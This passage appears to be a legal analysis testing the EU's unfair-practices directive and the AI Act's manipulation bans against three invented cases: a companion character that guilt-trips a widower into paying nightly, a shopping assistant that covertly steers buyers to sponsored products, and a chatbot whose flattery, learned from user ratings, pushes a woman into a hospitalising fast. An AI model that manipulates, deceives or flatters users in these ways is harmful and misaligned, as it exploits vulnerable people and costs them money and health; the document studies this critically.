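Tomas, who is 52, takes home €2,000 a month. His wife died in March, and he told his AI companion, a character called Vera, the same week. The app stored this in a note that the model processes in every later conversation. From April to July he says good night to Vera every evening, and each time the character reproaches him for leaving, often by alluding to his wife: "You know what it's like when someone just goes." It then offers a paid tier, at €25 for the rest of the evening, "so I can stay with you". Tomas pays on 96 of the 122 evenings, €2,400 in all. The company had instructed the model to offer the tier when users leave. The model learned the reproaches, which nobody wrote, because its training rewarded sales.

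These facts are close to current market practice. AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) counts 276 dark patterns in five of the most popular companion apps and lists promoting paid features as one of their likely purposes. All five commercial apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited sold premium features. The invented part is one app combining a reproach, a mention of a bereavement and a price in the same message every night.

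Vera's messages very probably amount to undue influence. The company has real power over Tomas because it controls a character that he talks to daily and would lose if he left the app. De Freitas and colleagues mention that Replika users reported something like grief even when the app only removed its erotic role-play. The reproach makes Tomas feel responsible for the character, as the courier's remark about his assessment could in *Orange Polska*, and the offer implies that Vera will leave unless he pays. He gets these messages 122 times in four months. Since the UCPD probably doesn't require intention, it hardly matters that no person wrote the reproaches.

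The same messages are a manipulative technique under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. They aren't incidental, because they increased the sales that the company rewarded in training. The authority would be wise not to call them deceptive as well, because Tomas knows that Vera is software and not his wife. Vera differs in this from a chatbot that DLA Piper (2025) lists among its examples of banned AI, which uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative and scam people.

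Because the messages were tailored to Tomas, an authority applying the UCPD has to imagine a reasonably careful person in his situation, who has lost a partner, told the character about it and talked to it every day since. The authority only has to show that the reproach was likely to make such a person buy the tier once. The number of purchases matters for harm but not for this benchmark, so the company would not rebut the case by saying that no careful person pays €25 on 96 evenings. Under the AI Act, the authority can also consider the effect on Tomas himself.

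The death of Tomas's wife is a specific misfortune under Article 9(c) of the UCPD, and the company's system stored that fact and used it to sell. However, a court might hold that a trader is aware only of what a human employee knows. That would weaken the case but not end it, because the pressure and its persistence would remain. Tomas cannot rely on Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, because bereavement is not on its list of vulnerabilities.

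Buying the tier is a transactional decision. The company's own tests would be the best evidence that the reproaches caused sales. Suppose it had tried two versions on random groups of users, and 4% bought the tier after a plain good night, compared with 11% after a reproach. On balance, 7 of every 11 sales in the second group would not have happened without the reproach. This would show that the reproach was likely to affect users' decisions, which is the last element needed under the UCPD.

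Under the AI Act, the authority must still prove significant harm. Tomas spent 30% of his take-home pay over the four months, though he might have spent some of that anyway. If the 64% is a rough guide to his case, the manipulation cost him about €1,500, which he could save again within a year or so. But the app added to the loss night after night, and the authority can consider the method's likely effect on widowed users who earn less than Tomas or borrow to pay. Significant harm is therefore more likely than not, though a strict court could easily disagree.

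Saar's *Deathly Chatbots under the AI Act* discusses the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had used Character.AI, and argues that the AI Act deals insufficiently with systems that influence people's emotions over a long time. Tomas's case partly supports this argument, because his four months of dependence on Vera will count for little unless the authority can show that they damaged his health, work or finances.

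The company's one good defence is that Tomas received something worth having. He saw the price every time, and without Vera he might have spent the money in a bar. Vera kept him company in the evenings during the worst months of his life, and earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that AI companions can relieve loneliness.

This defence justifies selling the evenings, but not using reproaches to sell them. If users valued the evenings as much as the company claims, a plain good night and a price list would have sold nearly as many, and the company's own test shows that this did not happen. The defence is stronger under the AI Act, because any value Tomas received reduces his financial harm.

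The company probably infringed the UCPD (90% confidence) and Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act (60%), but not Article 5(1)(b) (85%). A company may sell companionship to a widower, so if Vera had simply said good night and the app had listed the paid tier in a menu, the company would probably have infringed neither law, even if Tomas had spent the same amount.

### The shopping assistant that sounded neutral

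An online marketplace's assistant recommends products from many sellers, some of whom pay the marketplace for each sale the assistant brings them. The marketplace has instructed the model to favour the paying sellers' products and to sound neutral, so the assistant presents a sponsored kettle as "the best match for what you told me" and never mentions the payment. In a test with 100,000 purchases in each group, sponsored products made up 20% of purchases when the assistant ignored the payments and 32% when it took them into account. The marketplace estimates that customers who switched to a sponsored product because of the steering paid an average of €9 more than they otherwise would have.

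A rise of this size is realistic, and perhaps modest. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an eBook experiment with 2,012 participants, in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. The table below shows the results. The last column shows how accurately participants could identify the promoted books afterwards, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
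|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The marketplace's assistant most resembles the chatbot in the last row. Its instructions are similar, but it has less effect.

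An authority that called this an aggressive practice would probably lose. Nobody hurries the customers or makes them uncomfortable, and in *Compass Banca* the Court of Justice held that presenting offers in a way that triggers a bias is not in itself pressure. The authority could argue that the assistant confuses customers, which may be enough for undue influence. But customers who believe that paid advice is impartial are mistaken rather than confused, and the rules on misleading practices cover that kind of mistake.

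The case under those rules is strong. The assistant conceals a commercial purpose, which makes its recommendations a misleading omission under Article 7 of the UCPD. It may also breach a blacklist entry, added by a 2019 amendment, that prohibits traders from giving search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A customer who types "quiet kettle under €50" is effectively searching, but the marketplace could argue that a conversation does not produce "search results". The authority should therefore rely on both rules in case the court accepts that argument.

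Under the AI Act, the instruction to sound neutral is good evidence of a deceptive technique. The marketplace might cite paragraph 133 of the Guidelines, which, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes, describes personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative". That is reasonable for advertisements that people can recognise, but it doesn't help a company that passes off its advertisements as advice.

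The benchmark here is the average consumer, because the marketplace gave the model the same instructions for all customers and no vulnerable group is involved. In the experiment, only 14.6% of the people who used the covertly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, even though the participants were frequent readers choosing a kind of product they knew well. This weakens an argument the marketplace might make, that a careful shopper expects a shop to favour some products.

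In the marketplace's test, the steering changed, on balance, 12 purchases in every 100. The marketplace could object that customers don't mind, and the experiment partly supports this. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and participants paid nothing for them, whereas the marketplace's customers pay €9 more.

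A loss of €9 per affected customer is far below the significant harm that the AI Act requires. Across 100,000 purchases, the steering costs customers 12,000 × €9 = €108,000, but small losses to many people probably don't add up to significant harm. Neither Article 5(1)(a) nor Article 5(1)(b) is likely to apply.

The marketplace's best defence would be that customers can easily avoid the steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that a user prompt of thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect in all of them. The marketplace would say that a customer who asks for a plain comparison gets one.

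Customers have no reason to ask for protection against something they haven't noticed. Article 7 requires the trader to disclose its commercial purpose, so customers don't have to discover it themselves. In *Wind Tre*, it did not help the mobile operators that their customers could have switched the paid services off.

The chatbot likely infringes the UCPD as a misleading practice (90% confidence), but does not breach Article 5(1)(a) (95%) or Article 5(1)(b) (98%). Clearly labelling every sponsored recommendation would probably avoid the UCPD infringement. In the experiment, however, a warning and labels reduced steering only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically significant. A marketplace that labels its recommendations properly might therefore lawfully steer customers almost as effectively as one that does not. An authority could try to challenge this as a lack of professional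 diligence, but it would have to explain what more the trader should have done beyond telling customers which recommendations were sponsored.

The result under the AI Act depends on what the assistant sells. *Just Ask for a Table* treats harmful sponsored products as an exception, where educating users is not a solution. If the assistant steered people towards loans that cost each of them thousands of euros more, the same pretence of neutrality could well breach Article 5(1)(a).

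### The chatbot that praised a fast

A company that sells software to businesses also offers the public a free general chatbot. The chatbot has no paid version or advertisements, and the company makes no commercial use of the conversations. Ines, who is 34 and healthy, asks it how to lose some weight before a wedding. Over three weeks, it praises her willpower as exceptional and moves from suggesting that she skip breakfast to suggesting fourteen days on water alone. On the sixth day of the fast, she writes that she is dizzy and wonders whether she should eat. The chatbot answers that most people would give up at this point, but that she is not most people. On the ninth day she collapses, and she spends six days in hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm.

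The company had trained the model on users' ratings, and users tend to rate flattering replies highly. The company logs 400,000 conversations about dieting each month, and in one of every 2,000 the chatbot encourages a fast of more than five days.

Real chatbots have given dangerous dietary advice. Futurism's *Bad Influence* describes how testers posing as a thirteen-year-old girl obtained a monthly plan from ChatGPT with days of 800, 500, 300 and 0 calories. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) reports that a 60-year-old man poisoned himself by taking sodium bromide for three months after asking ChatGPT how to cut out table salt. The danger in those incidents came from the information. Ines's chatbot also used flattery to keep her going, which makes the ban on manipulation relevant.

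The UCPD almost certainly doesn't help her. Refusing food is not a decision about a product, however much the chatbot influenced it. Her continued use of the chatbot is an unconvincing candidate for the transactional decision, because the company earns nothing from it. Relying on it would also make the case about time spent chatting instead of a dangerous fast. The result would change if the chatbot had persuaded her to buy a €30 fasting programme from the company.

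The most doubtful point under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is whether flattery is a manipulative technique. People compliment each other all the time, and lawful persuasion may appeal to the emotions. If the chatbot had only praised Ines for going to the gym, nobody would call it manipulative. But on the sixth day it used a compliment to dismiss a symptom. Ines had noticed a good reason to stop, and the chatbot presented it as proof of how special she was. This impaired her ability to weigh the risk, and a court could reasonably call it manipulation.

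The company would say that any manipulation was incidental, because it never wanted anyone to starve. That is true of the fast, which did not serve the company's purposes, but the model learned to flatter because flattering replies earned higher ratings. A court that considered the technique should therefore reject the company's argument, though it might accept it if it looked only at the outcome.

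An average user might have broken the fast on the sixth day. The case could still succeed, because the Commission's example of a well-being chatbot refers only to "certain users" who might follow dangerous advice. The authority can also consider how gradually the chatbot led Ines to the fast. Few people would begin a fourteen-day fast on a stranger's advice, but more might after three weeks of small steps and constant praise.

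Ines belongs to none of the groups that Article 5(1)(b) protects, but among the many people asking about diets, some will be children and some will have a long-term eating disorder, which can count as a disability. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a study in which 26 patients spent ten days using a chatbot made for people with eating disorders. Many of its replies were wrong or inappropriate, and none of the patients questioned any of its mistakes. The study was small and its chatbot was specialised, but the finding suggests that such users may be particularly unlikely to resist bad advice.

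An authority could therefore investigate the system on behalf of these users as well. It would need evidence that the chatbot exploited their age or illness, for instance by praising an anorexic user for the thinness she feared losing. Flattering everybody in the same way is probably not enough. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that when both bans seem to apply, the authority should look at the predominant feature of the exploitation. In Ines's case, that is the technique.

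Her messages are good evidence that the chatbot changed her decision. She had asked for help losing weight, not for a fast, and on the sixth day she was considering eating until she read the chatbot's reply. The company might argue that she was determined to look good at the wedding and would have continued anyway, which is possible, but the question she typed suggests otherwise.

Harm is easy to establish here, because a disturbed heart rhythm and six days in hospital are clearly significant, and the company could have foreseen something of the kind. One in 2,000 of 400,000 monthly conversations is 200. If one in ten of those users follows the advice, 20 people a month start a long fast, and if one in twenty of them needs treatment, the company should expect about one hospital patient a month. Psychiatric Times also mentions a study of six AI platforms in which between 32% and 41% of replies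 contained harmful content about restricting food or about body image. That study included systems that have since been replaced, such as Google's Bard, so it is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots give such replies. However, it makes it hard for a provider to claim that the risk was unknown.

The company's strongest argument is that it took precautions. A notice in every conversation warned that the chatbot makes mistakes and is not a doctor, and the chatbot encouraged a long fast in only one of 2,000 conversations about dieting. The company can also argue that no provider can make a language model perfectly safe, and that a ban with fines in the millions should not apply to a rare failure.

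The argument would deserve to succeed if the company could not have predicted the failure. But it had 200 of these conversations in its logs every month and could have found them by searching for long fasts. A warning about mistakes is also little help to a user when the chatbot is talking her out of her doubts, and the Commission does not accept general warnings as sufficient where health is concerned. A company that had looked for these conversations and corrected the model within days would be in a much better position than one that relied on a warning.

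Ines probably has no case under the UCPD (90% confidence). The company has probably breached Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act (65%), but on the facts known about her it has probably not breached Article 5(1)(b) (85%). Confidence in the Article 5(1)(a) breach is limited because no court has decided when flattery becomes manipulation. If the chatbot had answered her message on the sixth day by telling her to eat and see a doctor, the company would probably not be liable under the ban, even if she had ignored the advice and collapsed three days later.

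### Results

The last column gives the single change that would reverse each finding of an infringement or breach in the same row.

| Invented system | UCPD | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Change that would reverse the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion that reproaches a widower | Infringement: aggressive (90%) | Breach (60%) | No breach (85%) | The character says a plain good night |
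| Shopping assistant that hides sponsorship | Infringement: misleading (90%) | No breach (95%) | No breach (98%) | The assistant clearly labels sponsored products |
| General chatbot that encourages a fast | No infringement (90%) | Breach (65%) | No breach (85%) | The chatbot tells the dizzy user to eat and see a doctor |
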